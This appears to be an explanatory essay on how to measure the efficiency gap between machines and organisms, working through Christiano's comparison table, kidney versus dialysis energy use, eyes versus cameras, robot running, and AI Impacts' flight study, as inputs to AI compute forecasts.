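# Choosing the efficiency metric and the moment of parity when comparing machines with organisms

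## Why machines are compared with organisms, and what has been found

Engineers and evolution have often worked on the same problem, and researchers sometimes compare how efficient their solutions are. Solar panels and green plants, for example, both collect energy from sunlight. Panels turn about ten times as much of the incoming light into usable energy. But their payback time, which is how long a device must run to return the energy or money spent on making it, is thousands of times longer. The fastest water plants double in about half a day, while a large solar installation needs something like 4,000 days to earn back its cost. Both measures sound fair, so whether engineers appear to have overtaken evolution or to be still far behind depends on which one is used.

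Those figures are rough estimates by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He and others mainly wanted to know about a computer that could do what a human brain does, which nobody had yet built. Nobody can measure the efficiency of a machine before it exists, but researchers can work out how far pumps, cameras and aircraft each fall short of their natural counterparts. If the shortfalls are similar, researchers can use the usual shortfall as a guess about the next machine.

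The guess matters because the estimate of how much computing power a machine needs scales in proportion to it. Suppose a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of computing speed). If machines tend to be ten times less efficient than organisms, a machine with the brain's abilities would need about 10^16 FLOP/s. If they tend to be a thousand times less efficient, it would need about 10^18. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) includes a correction of this kind. Its "biological anchors" framework uses the computation performed by brains and evolution to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

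### Terms and a formula

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so "3 OOM worse" means a thousand times worse. Efficiency is the performance a machine or organism delivers per unit of a stated input, such as energy, mass or money. The reference organism is the species or organ whose performance the machine must match. Parity is the point at which the machine equals that organism on a stated measure of performance.

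Parity concerns performance alone. A machine can reach it while burning a hundred times as much energy as the organism, and the efficiency gap expresses that excess:

gap = log₁₀ (organism's efficiency / machine's efficiency)

The efficiency gap between a machine and an organism is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). It is positive when the machine is less efficient, 0 when the two are equal, and negative when the machine is more efficient. Solar panels have a gap of about −1 in conversion efficiency.

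A dialysis machine draws 2–3 kW, but a patient needs it for only about ten hours a week, so Christiano estimated its average draw at 170 W. He estimated that a kidney uses about 0.5 W. If the two do the same work, the dialysis machine is 170/0.5 = 340 times less efficient, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

The formula is exact, but it often relies on inexact inputs. Christiano had no measurement of the kidney's power consumption, so he estimated it by multiplying the whole body's consumption, about 80 W, by the kidney's share of body mass, about half a percent. If the kidney used ten times as much power as he estimated, the gap would shrink to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

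### Christiano's table

Christiano set out his comparisons in an undated, informal document of about eight pages. He treats a camera sensor from 2003 as fifteen years old, so the document dates from about 2018. His main claim is that human artefacts typically need 2–3 orders of magnitude more energy or mass than their biological counterparts to reach a given level of performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further 2–4 orders of magnitude. He wrote that the gap seemed "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent" compared with his first estimates.

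His summary table has nine rows covering seven technologies. The V100 in the table is an Nvidia graphics processor of the kind AI developers used at the time.

| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Machine's standing (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial hearts | Heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Plants | Conversion efficiency | 1 better |
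| Solar power | Plants | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 2 worse |
| V100 processor | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 processor | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance at a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Not specified | Energy cost | 2 worse |

Not all the rows fit the claim above them. Six cover what a machine consumes in operation. Of these, dialysis and locomotion fall within the range of 2–3 OOM worse, while hearts, processors and photodetectors reach only one end of it. In solar conversion, machines do better than organisms. The three rows on payback and manufacture range from 2 to 4 OOM worse.

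In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's framework and the arguments around it, Scott Alexander had hoped the table would reveal something like a law. He found estimates spanning five orders of magnitude, from machines being one order of magnitude better than nature to four worse. He also doubted that the estimates were stable, since solar power had been several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades earlier and might be better than nature a few decades later. He still thought the table made the subject less mystical, since nature usually wins by a finite amount, typically a few orders of magnitude.

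That seems about right, though whether the gaps count as "consistent" depends on how they are used. They mostly lie between 1 and 4 orders of magnitude, which tells a good deal to a reader who had no idea whether a dialysis machine was ten times or ten billion times worse than a kidney. They are much less useful to someone who wants to multiply an estimate of the brain by the typical gap, because gaps of 1 and 4 orders of magnitude lead to machines that differ by a factor of a thousand.

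The table also differs in places from the working below it. For energy storage, Christiano compared a plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The plant took around 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to make it, and the liver took about 12, a gap of roughly 3 OOM, where the table has 2. For the cost of manufacturing processors, he calculates about 5 OOM, where the table has 4. He calls solar panels only "a little bit more efficient" than photosynthesis, which is hard to reconcile with the table's factor of ten. For locomotion he shows no calculation, only some notes on a robot arm, a human arm, the smallest drone and the smallest flying insect, under a list of things he would like to look at.

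None of this is surprising in a set of working notes, and Christiano acknowledged the gaps. He wanted a better sense of the distribution, especially how often machines are more than three orders of magnitude worse. He also wanted a more serious attempt at a representative sample, though he admitted that it is hard to say what "representative" would mean here. Still, a version of the table went into Cotra's report. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* says the report credits it to Danny Hernandez, based on Christiano's research.

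### Why the gap might be constant

It is not obvious why the gap should be similar for a kidney and an eye, since the two organs have almost nothing in common as mechanisms, and neither do the machines that imitate them. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) defended Cotra's framework as the least bad way to forecast AI, but conceded that a roughly constant gap across domains is "quite intuition-bending" and that the written support for it is small and fragile.

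The same commenter sketched a possible theory. Evolution and human engineering are both ways of searching for designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, the quality of what each finds may depend mainly on how much of the space of designs it covers, and hardly at all on whether the object is an eye or a kidney. The gap between machines and organisms would then reflect a difference in searching power, and it would be about the same for every kind of object.

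The measure must be one that both natural selection and engineers' efforts tended to improve, which rules out many comparisons. Christiano himself doubted that the dialysis industry had worked hard on efficiency or cost, so a large gap there may reflect the industry's priorities more than the limits of engineering. In a comment on AI Impacts' *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a reader with experience of bio-inspired design noted that natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and so produces few designs that are optimal on any one measure unless the pressure on that measure was strong. Organisms also work under constraints that engineers can avoid. Their chemistry is organic and runs at room temperature, many of them must assemble and copy themselves, and they usually have only the energy and materials they can gather.

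The reader concluded from this that biology is the place to look for high efficiency, because scarcity is constant in most environments. If so, organisms should compare best with machines in a survey that measures efficiency. A survey of speed or lifting power might give very different results.

The defence of this style of reasoning is empirical. The commenter wrote that people have tried it on a few cases where they know the answer, and it "kinda sorta works". That modest claim fits the evidence, which covers seven technologies with a spread of five orders of magnitude.

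### The AI Impacts project

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, set out in December 2019 to do the job more systematically. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems on which both engineers and evolution would do better if they could. They include flying, jumping, pumping blood, detecting light, storing energy, adhesiveness and toxicity. The plan was to find the best solution from each side, to collect figures on performance, and where possible to follow the engineered solutions through time. Five questions would then be put to each problem:

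1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best current design, and then to match, double and triple it?
2. What shape does the engineers' performance curve have around the point where they first match evolution?
3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first machines that match evolution's performance, compared with evolution's best?
4. Once engineers have an equally good solution, how long do they take to find a more efficient one?
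5. How similar in design are the first equally good machines to evolution's best solutions?

The third question is the important one for forecasting AI, but Christiano does not answer it in his table. He mostly compares organisms with the machines of his own day, regardless of how long those machines had been in use. By his own rough history, solar panels became practical in the 1960s, at a price about 2 OOM higher than when he wrote. The gap he measured in 2018 therefore reflects half a century of improvement that the first practical panels lacked. The first computer to match a brain will also lack such improvement, so a gap measured from mature technologies will probably make it look better than it is. The fourth question is how long this early disadvantage lasts.

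AI Impacts also said that the more alike the answers turned out to be across problems, the more strongly it would expect AI to fit the same pattern.

There is little data so far. The project page still lists the work as in progress, with no results, and the twelve case studies on AI Impacts' wiki are all about flight. Ronny Fernandez brought most of them together in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which covers two animals and nine machines. When he measured efficiency as distance times mass carried per unit of energy, the best animal was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine (0.3 to 0.9 orders of magnitude). When he counted only distance per unit of energy, the best animal was between 3,000 and 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine (roughly 3.5 to 4.3 orders of magnitude).

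As with solar power, the choice of metric changes the result, here even within one careful study of flight. Christiano's two solar rows differ because one counts the cost of building and the other doesn't. The two flight figures both count only energy in operation, yet they differ by about 3 OOM. Fernandez called his results weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, partly because the set is small and partly because neither the animals nor the machines had been optimised purely for either measure. His headline figures also compare the best animal with the best machine, so they don't settle the third question either.

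### The choices an analyst has to make

Measuring the efficiency gap between a machine and an organism requires several decisions beforehand. Researchers first have to define exactly what task both must perform and choose which organism sets the standard. They then have to choose which input to use in measuring efficiency. Christiano's phrase "energy/mass" combines two inputs that can give different answers. By his figures, the pump that drives an artificial ventricle has 20 to 50 times the mass of a whole heart, while he expected an artificial heart to use less than 20 times the power of a natural one.

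The analyst must then decide whether to count only what the machine consumes in operation or also what its manufacture consumed, a choice that reverses the conclusion about solar panels. Next, the analyst must choose the moment of parity, because a technology that has just matched its reference organism will show a different gap from the same technology fifty years later.

Once those matters are settled for one technology, the next steps are to decide which other technologies belong in the survey, combine their gaps into one figure, and test whether that figure holds up. Only then does it make sense to ask whether the figure applies to brains and AI, where the job is hard to define and the brain's efficiency is known only to within a few orders of magnitude.

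## Defining the job both must do

An analyst has to decide what counts as performance before calculating an efficiency. For a kidney, that could be litres of blood cleaned or a year of life for someone whose own kidneys have failed, and the two give different efficiency gaps between machine and organism. It is safest to specify the service, its amount and its conditions before looking up power figures, because an analyst who starts with the power figures usually ends up comparing whatever jobs they happen to cover.

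### The functional unit

Life-cycle assessment includes a standard way to define the job. Environmental analysts use these assessments to add up the energy, materials and pollution behind a product, from raw materials to disposal, often to find out which of two products does less harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules in ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. ISO 14044 (ISO, 2006) treats a claim that one product is better than a competitor, or equal to it, as a claim about products that perform the same function. The analyst specifies that function with a functional unit, a measured quantity of service, and relates every input to it.

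In a companion report of worked examples, ISO (2012) uses wall paint, for which the relevant quantities are area, opacity and durability. Suppose one paint covers 10 square metres per litre and lasts five years, while another covers 8 and lasts ten. Keeping 80 square metres covered for ten years takes 16 litres of the first, in two coats five years apart, but only 10 litres of the second, even though the first covers more area per litre.

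The functional unit should contain only what the product must do. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA* separates obligatory properties from those that customers like and those they don't care about. For example, a drinks container must not leak, but it doesn't have to be easy to hold. Organisms have no customers, so analysts have to decide which properties are obligatory based on the purpose of the comparison, and analysts with different purposes can reasonably disagree.

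### The kidney

Christiano's gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude between dialysis machines and kidneys rests on his guess that the kidneys use 0.5 W. That guess is far too low. According to the organ table in the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*, kidneys make up 0.5% of body weight but use 8% of the body's energy at rest.

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2010), in *Specific metabolic rates of major organs and tissues across adulthood*, tested the standard figures for organs on 131 healthy adults. They measured each person's organs by magnetic resonance imaging and the whole body's energy use from the gases the person breathed, then checked whether the organs added up to the total. The standard rate for kidneys is 440 kcal per kilogram per day, and the average pair weighed 0.29 kg:

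440 × 0.29 ≈ 128 kcal per day ≈ 6.2 W

The range that Wang and colleagues fitted to all their subjects was a little lower and implies 4.7 to 6.0 W. A table in *Insulin resistance, selfish brain, and selfish immune system* gives 600 kJ per day, or about 7 W. So kidneys use roughly twelve times as much power as Christiano guessed, and against his 170 W for the machine the gap becomes

log₁₀ (170 / 6.2) ≈ 1.4 OOM

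The correction removes more than an order of magnitude without any change to the machine.

Christiano's 170 W has held up better, though the figure depends on what the analyst includes. *Comparing environmental footprints of haemodialysis and online haemodiafiltration in Italy* (Larkin, Ligabue and colleagues, 2026) is a life-cycle assessment from a hospital in Modena, with one patient-year of treatment, or 156 sessions, as its functional unit. Each session of ordinary haemodialysis used 2.1 kWh for the machine and 3.1 kWh for purifying the water, which averages 93 W over the year. Other clinics use much more. *Green nephrology and eco-dialysis* (Piccoli, Cupisti and colleagues, 2020) cites Australian measurements of 6.2 kWh per session with an individual water purifier and 12.0 to 19.6 kWh in two units with a central one. The highest figure, 20.7 kWh, comes from *Meet and greet but avoid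 the heat*.

Here is what those figures do to the gap, with the kidneys held at 6.2 W:

| What counts on the machine's side | Average power | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine alone, Modena | 37 W | 0.8 |
| Machine and water purification, Modena | 93 W | 1.2 |
| Christiano's estimate | 170 W | 1.4 |
| Highest published electricity use | 369 W | 1.8 |
| Whole treatment, with supplies and travel, Modena | 1,900 W | 2.5 |

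The last row is based on the 60,290 MJ that Larkin and colleagues attribute to a patient-year, including disposable filters and tubing, waste, and patient and staff travel. It is not strictly comparable with the other rows, because it counts the fuel used to generate the electricity as well as the electricity itself. Still, the gap is again almost exactly the one Christiano gave, though for entirely different reasons.

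A year of dialysis cleans less blood than a year of kidney function, among other differences, but all of these rows count the two as the same service. In the Modena model, blood passes through the filter at about 350 mL a minute for four hours, three times a week. Even if the filter removed all the waste, it would clean only 252 litres of blood a week, or an average of 25 mL a minute. A healthy pair of kidneys filters about 100 mL of plasma a minute, day and night. Dialysis therefore compares at least four times worse per litre cleaned than per patient-year, which raises Christiano's corrected gap from 1.4 to about 2.0 OOM.

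Timing matters too, because waste and water build up between sessions. Some patients dialyse at home for up to six nights a week to get closer to what a kidney does, which can nearly double carbon emissions. The review *Effectiveness of Interventions to Reduce Carbon‐Emissions Within Secondary Healthcare* gives 3,818 kg of CO₂ equivalent per patient-year for the usual three sessions a week in hospital, and 3,901 to 7,197 kg for home treatment, depending on the regime.

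Kidneys also make hormones, including erythropoietin, which prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, and they convert vitamin D into its active form. Dialysis does neither, so patients take drugs instead. Larkin and colleagues left drugs out of their assessment for lack of data. Piccoli and colleagues thought the drugs' environmental impact might be as high as that of the disposable supplies, but said it was very hard to estimate.

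Kidneys also go wherever a person goes, while hemodialysis uses too much water to carry. *Environmental footprint of in-center hemodialysis in Türkiye* reports that a four-hour session uses 493 litres, of which the purifier discards 288.

The 1.4 OOM figure is a fair estimate of how far the electricity used to keep a patient alive by dialysis exceeds the energy the kidneys would have used. It probably understates the gap for a machine that does everything a kidney does, since the functions dialysis leaves out would take additional energy.

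### The eye

Kidneys and dialysis machines share one main output, but an eye has several, and it is hard to decide how to combine them. Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared electronic image sensors with the human visual system on power consumption, visual field, resolution in space and time, and several signal and noise properties. They concluded that cameras still fell short of the eye after 40 years of progress.

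Christiano took his figures for the eye from their results. He picked out a 2003 Atmel sensor as the most balanced. By his reading, it used about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) more power than the eye, had 1 OOM lower resolution in time, and was 2 OOM less precise. Multiplied together, these factors give a gap of about 4 OOM. By this method, he put the Atmel sensor 4–5 OOM below the eye and most cameras about 6 OOM below it.

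Christiano then decided that this method overrated the eye, because it combined the eye's best scores on every property, and no eye is sharp, fast and sensitive in the dark at once. The published limit for dim light is where people stop seeing colours, but an eye has probably lost much of its sharpness before then. The figure for sharpness comes from the centre of the visual field, and most of the field is far blurrier. People can detect very fast flicker, but the tests use coarse patterns. He therefore cut the Atmel's gap to 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and his best guess for photodetectors in general was about 3.

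That correction is surely in the right direction, but its size is a matter of judgement. It would be better to choose one scene at one brightness, measure everything the eye delivers there, and ask how much power a camera would need to deliver the same.

Multiplication itself is legitimate under certain conditions. The efficiency gap is about inputs, so a shortfall in frame rate or precision has to be converted into the extra power needed to make it good. If power rises as some exponent *a* of each property, the gap is

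gap = log₁₀ (machine's power / eye's power) + sum of *a* × (shortfall in each property, in OOM)

Simple multiplication sets every *a* to 1. That is reasonable for the number of pixels or frames, since ten identical cameras deliver ten times as many pixels for ten times the power. Christiano thought most of the properties behaved like this, but precision may not. An engineer who improves precision by averaging repeated readings needs a hundred readings to cut random noise tenfold, so *a* is 2 and the Atmel's gap becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 OOM. If a better pixel design would improve precision without using more power, *a* is 0 and the gap is 2 OOM.

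The properties must also be distinct. A noisy sensor can lower several measures of signal and noise at once, so multiplying them together would penalize the camera repeatedly for one fault. Surplus performance is also a problem, because a camera that takes a thousand times more frames per second than anyone can see would get 3 OOM of credit for something the job doesn't require.

Skorka and Joseph avoided multiplication by defining their figure of merit as the gap of the weakest property. On Christiano's reading, the Atmel sensor would score 2 orders of magnitude. The rule is sensible for an engineer deciding what to improve next, because one bad property can spoil a camera and better performance elsewhere can't make up for it. But it measures how far the camera is from parity, and is little help in estimating how much power a camera at parity would use.

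If the job is defined narrowly enough, the shortfall disappears. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compared eyes and cameras as sensors for a running animal or robot and found them tied on two measures. Both can detect single photons, and an eye has about as many light-sensitive cells as the latest phone cameras had pixels.

### Parts and wholes

The tie was one result among many. Burden and colleagues wanted to know why legged robots ran so much worse than animals, and suspected that the robots' parts might be to blame. They divided a runner into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. They then looked for measures that apply to insects, mammals and robots alike, and collected figures from published work. These are some of the results, from Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*:

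| Measure | Biology | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | 2.7 petrol engine, 0.2 battery |
| Delivered power (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 petrol engine, 10.9 battery |
| Frame stiffness for its density (MPa·m³/kg) | under 10 | 71, carbon fibre |
| Actuator torque (N·m/kg) | 6–133 | 14–164, electric motor |
| Actuator power (W/kg) | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000, electric motor |
| Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
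| Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | about 10 |
| Signal delay, as a fraction of a limb's natural period | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| Neurons | 10⁶ to 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ to 10⁶, artificial |

Engineered parts match or beat biological ones on most of these. Motors can turn more than 90% of their energy into movement, against about 30% for muscle, which makes muscle 0.5 orders of magnitude less efficient. Biology keeps an advantage in stored energy, the number of touch and strain sensors, and the size of its neural networks. It also does relatively better in small runners, so better parts would help a robot cockroach more than a robot dog.

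The comparison of brains with chips is the weakest of the set. The team counted artificial neurons because they are the closest match to real ones, but most robots run on ordinary processors. Commenting on the work in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) said he knew of no rigorous attempt to compare the computing done by a transistor with that done by a neuron.

Even so, animals as whole runners beat machines on range, agility and robustness. A machine can excel on one measure and still be worse overall. Ranger, a walking robot, covered 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge and used half as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a walking human, an efficiency gap of −0.3 OOM. But it walked on a smooth track it was designed for, and a small rock could have brought it down. People can keep walking long after such a battery is flat, over ground that would stop Ranger within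 a few steps.

To test whether parts explain the difference, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best of every component, including fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre skeleton, muscles, distributed sensors, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspected that roboticists still couldn't make it run like an animal, even in a simulation where the frame never breaks and the controller knows everything about its surroundings. They concluded that the problem must lie in putting the parts together. Improving one part can make another worse. A gearbox, for example, gives a motor more torque but adds weight and wastes energy. Other effects appear only when the parts work together, and there are far too many combinations to try.

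This is an argument by elimination, backed by the judgement of five experienced researchers. Nobody built or simulated the cyborg. The parts might also be more to blame than they seem if the team measured the wrong things about them, which Burden himself suggested as one way to read the results.

Under either explanation, scores for parts are a poor guide to the performance of the whole, and there is no number for the whole that could replace them. Burden and colleagues once planned to score complete runners numerically, but gave up because existing measures of agility and robustness missed what seemed obvious to anyone watching. They also didn't want to embarrass colleagues by ranking their robots.

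Running therefore has no single efficiency gap in orders of magnitude. A survey that uses figures for motors or struts instead will probably make machines look more efficient than they are. The heart and the photodetector in Christiano's table are also parts, so using them as evidence about a complete machine assumes that engineers are as good at integrating components as they are at making them.

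### Testing whether two jobs are the same

A machine and an organism do the same job if someone who needed the service would accept either, with nothing added. The job should be described without naming the machine or the organism, and the description should give an amount, a duration and the conditions. A kidney and a dialysis machine do the same job if it is to remove a stated amount of urea from the blood of a person lying in a clinic, but not if it is to keep someone's blood healthy for a year while they go about their life.

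When the machine and the organism don't do the same job, the analyst can narrow the job to what both do, or add whatever the machine lacks and count the extra inputs. Narrowing is hard in practice because measurements of an organ's energy use are rarely broken down by function.

Larkin and colleagues compared two forms of dialysis on the same model of machine, and even these did not strictly do the same job. Patients live longer on haemodiafiltration, which also flushes fluid through the filter, than on ordinary haemodialysis. Haemodiafiltration's emissions were less than 3% higher per patient-year, but the difference would grow over a patient's lifetime, because the patient would live longer and continue treatment. Comparing emissions per lifetime without accounting for the extra years of life would count the better treatment's main benefit against it.

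A result that depends on a condition nobody thought important is a warning sign that the job is poorly defined. Burden noted that fat gives animals a large advantage in range if a runner must carry all its energy from the start, but that the advantage disappears if there are petrol stations or sockets along the way. The definition is therefore incomplete until the analyst says whether refuelling is allowed.

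The two sides also start from different materials. Christiano thought this made his own energy-storage comparison unfair to the engineers. Their storage plant starts from electricity, which is ready to use and is closer to ATP, the molecule cells use directly for energy, than to the liver's sugar.

The hardest cases are organs that do several jobs on one energy budget. An animal uses its brain to run, but also to find food, attract mates and watch for predators, and nobody knows how much of the brain is needed for running. Burden gives the example of a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons while it is a pupa. The adult still flies, feeds and finds hosts with fewer than 400. A comparison that counts all of the brain's energy use as energy for movement may therefore be including mostly neurons that do other jobs.

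## Measuring efficiency by energy and by mass

After defining the job, an analyst has to choose what to divide performance by, usually energy or mass. Mass causes more trouble because it can appear on either side of the division. It is an input when an engineer quotes a motor's power per kilogram, but part of the performance when a haulier charges for tonnes carried over a distance. AI Impacts scored the same eleven fliers with and without mass in the performance, which helps show how much this matters.

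### How AI Impacts scored the fliers

Ronny Fernandez and his colleagues at AI Impacts chose their cases informally. They began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, picking the two animals because both travel long distances but have very different bodies. These three scored so similarly on mass times distance per unit of energy that the team looked for machines designed to save fuel. They added a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a large motorised fan), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic on about a gallon of fuel. The other five are ordinary planes, from the Wright Flyer to the Airbus A320, which the team included "for reasons that are now obscure". They also wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them.

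The best animal was chosen from only two candidates, compared with nine for the best machine. Including more animals could raise the animals' top score but never lower it.

For each flier, the team made a low and a high estimate from the least and most favourable inputs. A 747 burns 10.77 kg of fuel per kilometre on a medium-haul flight, or about 474 MJ. Fernandez didn't know the plane's weight in flight, so *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) uses the empty weight of 184 tonnes for the low estimate and the maximum take-off weight of 397 tonnes for the high one. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) combines an average ground speed of 12 m/s with a power of 50 W, then multiplies by the weight of a light adult (5.9 kg) or a heavy one (12.7 kg). That range is probably too wide, since a heavy bird presumably needs more power than a light one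 and the paper uses 50 W for both.

A monarch butterfly's range depends mainly on how much it flaps. *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its high estimate on a monarch that soars 85% of the time and cruises gently for the rest, and its low estimate on one that flaps hard half the time. Fernandez found no usable figure for the energy a monarch uses when flapping, so he used one for another butterfly.

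The team let fliers glide without limit and did not count energy they took from moving air as energy used. Wind could also lower a flier's score. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) uses the plane's ground speed of 4.4 m/s, but the Wrights were flying into a headwind. If the wind blew at 9 m/s, the plane's airspeed was three times its ground speed, and its true efficiency was about 0.5 orders of magnitude better than its score.

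These are the central estimates for five of the eleven, with masses at the middle of each range:

| Flier | Mass (kg) | Mass × distance / energy (kg·m/J) | Distance / energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.0006 | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 9.3 | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm | 3.8 | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 306 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 290,000 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |

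On transport efficiency, which is mass times distance per unit of energy, the best animal is the albatross and the best machine is the 747. The albatross leads by 2 to 8 times. The lower figure compares its worst score with the 747's best, and the higher figure compares its best score with the 747's worst. On distance per unit of energy, without mass, the best animal is the butterfly and the best machine is the model plane. The butterfly leads by 3,000 to 20,000 times, and the 747 is the worst machine.

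### Why the two results differ

Distance per unit of energy is just transport efficiency divided by the flier's mass:

distance / energy = (mass × distance / energy) / mass

For the butterfly, 0.21 / 0.0006 = 350 m/J, which is the 350,000 m/kJ in the table. For the 747, 0.61 / 290,000 = 0.0000021 m/J, or 0.0021 m/kJ.

In orders of magnitude (OOM), dividing by mass becomes a subtraction, which shows how much of a gap comes from size. The monarch butterfly travels 8.2 OOM farther than the 747 per unit of energy, but the 747 is 8.7 OOM heavier, so the butterfly is 0.5 OOM behind on transport efficiency. A swarm of about 480 million monarchs would weigh as much as a 747 and use nearly three times as much energy per kilometre.

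The butterfly's lead over the model plane has the same explanation. *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm* (Fernandez, 2020) gives the plane's weight as 5.0 kg with a full tank and 2.7 kg dry. On the central estimates, the butterfly leads it by 4.0 OOM, of which 3.8 come from being lighter and 0.2 from flying more efficiently. The ranking of all eleven fliers by distance per unit of energy is almost exactly their order from lightest to heaviest. The main exception is the albatross, which beats a model plane less than half its weight.

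Dividing by mass would be harmless if heavy fliers were much better than light ones at turning energy into travel, but they are not. The physicist David MacKay explains why with a simple model of flight in Life Itself's *Planes II*. A flier stays up by throwing air downwards, and it also has to push aside the air in front of it. The force it needs is

force = ½ *c ρ A v*² + ½ (*mg*)² / (*ρ v*² *w*²)

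where *c* is the drag coefficient, *ρ* the density of the air, *A* the frontal area, *v* the speed, *m* the mass, *w* the wingspan and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Drag, before the plus sign, rises with speed. The cost of staying up, after it, falls with speed, because a fast flier meets more air each second and can push it down more gently. The total is smallest at the speed where the two are equal, and there the speed and the density cancel out:

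force = *mg* × √(*cA* / *w*²)

The square root depends only on the flier's shape. Its inverse is the lift-to-drag ratio, which is also how many metres a flier can glide forward for each metre it drops. If an engine or a muscle turns a fraction *e* of its fuel into useful work, then

transport efficiency = *e* × (lift-to-drag ratio) / *g*

The formula doesn't include size or weight. MacKay takes jet engines to be about one-third efficient and lists a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 for an early 747. These values give 0.61 kg·m/J, the same as Fernandez's central estimate from fuel consumption. The model implies that fliers carrying the same fraction of their weight as fuel should have about the same range, whatever their size. MacKay puts that range at roughly 13,000 km. A bar-tailed godwit, which weighs about 1 kg, has flown 11,000 km without stopping, and a 747 has flown 16,560 km.

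Size still has some effect, because shape and muscle change with it. MacKay lists a lift-to-drag ratio of 12 for a common tern and 20 for an albatross. Among very small fliers the pattern can reverse. *Size-Dependent Scaling of Stingless Bee Flight Metabolism Reveals an Energetic Benefit* (Duell, Klok and colleagues, 2022) reports that metabolic rate while hovering rose with the 2.11th power of body mass across 13 species of bee. A bee ten times as heavy therefore used about 130 times as much power, whereas in larger insects and birds power rises more slowly than weight. Size has a bigger effect on land. According to *Insect-Inspired Robots*, an ant needs about twenty times as much energy to move each unit of its weight as an animal of 2 to 3 kg does.

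### Cost of transport

Biologists and roboticists often turn the ratio upside down and use weight in place of mass, which removes the units:

cost of transport = energy / (weight × distance) = 1 / (*g* × transport efficiency)

With *g* at 9.81 m/s², the three best-known fliers in the study come out as follows:

- Albatross: 1 / (9.81 × 2.2) ≈ 0.046
- Boeing 747-400: 1 / (9.81 × 0.61) ≈ 0.17
- Wright Flyer: 1 / (9.81 × 0.042) ≈ 2.4

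The energy a 747 uses to fly a kilometre would therefore lift the plane 170 metres if there were no losses. An albatross's energy for a kilometre would lift it 46 metres, and the Wright Flyer's would lift it 2.4 km. The efficiency gaps relative to the albatross are the same as before because *g* cancels: 0.6 orders of magnitude for the 747 and 1.7 for the Wright Flyer. The size of the gap therefore depends on the date an analyst picks.

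The energy in the formula can be either the fuel consumed or the mechanical work done, and fields differ in which they use. *Comparing Aerodynamic Efficiency in Birds and Bats Suggests Better Flight Performance*, for example, uses mechanical energy. A 747's cost of transport is 0.17 in fuel but only about 0.06 in work, because its engines lose two-thirds of the fuel's energy. Using fuel for one side of a comparison and work for the other would therefore cause an error of a factor of about three, which is nearly the albatross's entire lead.

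### Measuring both sides against a physical limit

The formula for transport efficiency also gives an upper limit. With a perfect engine (*e* = 1), a flier with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 could reach at most 20 / 9.81 ≈ 2.0 kg·m/J. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* derives this limit from gliding. An airliner that drops one metre for every 20 it travels loses about 0.5 J of potential energy per kilogram per metre, which the engines have to replace in level flight.

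The 747 reaches 30% of this ceiling, the butterfly 10% and the Wright Flyer 2%. The albatross reaches 108%, which is impossible for a flier that powers its own flight. Even the low estimate for the albatross, 1.4 kg·m/J, would require muscles to be 70% efficient, and real muscle is about 30% efficient.

*Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost* estimates that an 8.5 kg albatross needs 81 W of mechanical power to fly at 70 km/h. If the bird's total power use is 50 W, its muscles could supply at most 15 W of mechanical power. The rest comes from the wind through dynamic soaring, which lets albatrosses travel a long way with little apparent effort (Richardson, Wakefield and Phillips, 2018, *Flight speed and performance of the wandering albatross with respect to wind*).

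Suppose instead that the bird had to flap all the way. At 30% efficiency its muscles would use 270 W, and its transport efficiency would be

8.5 kg × 19.4 m/s / 270 W ≈ 0.61 kg·m/J

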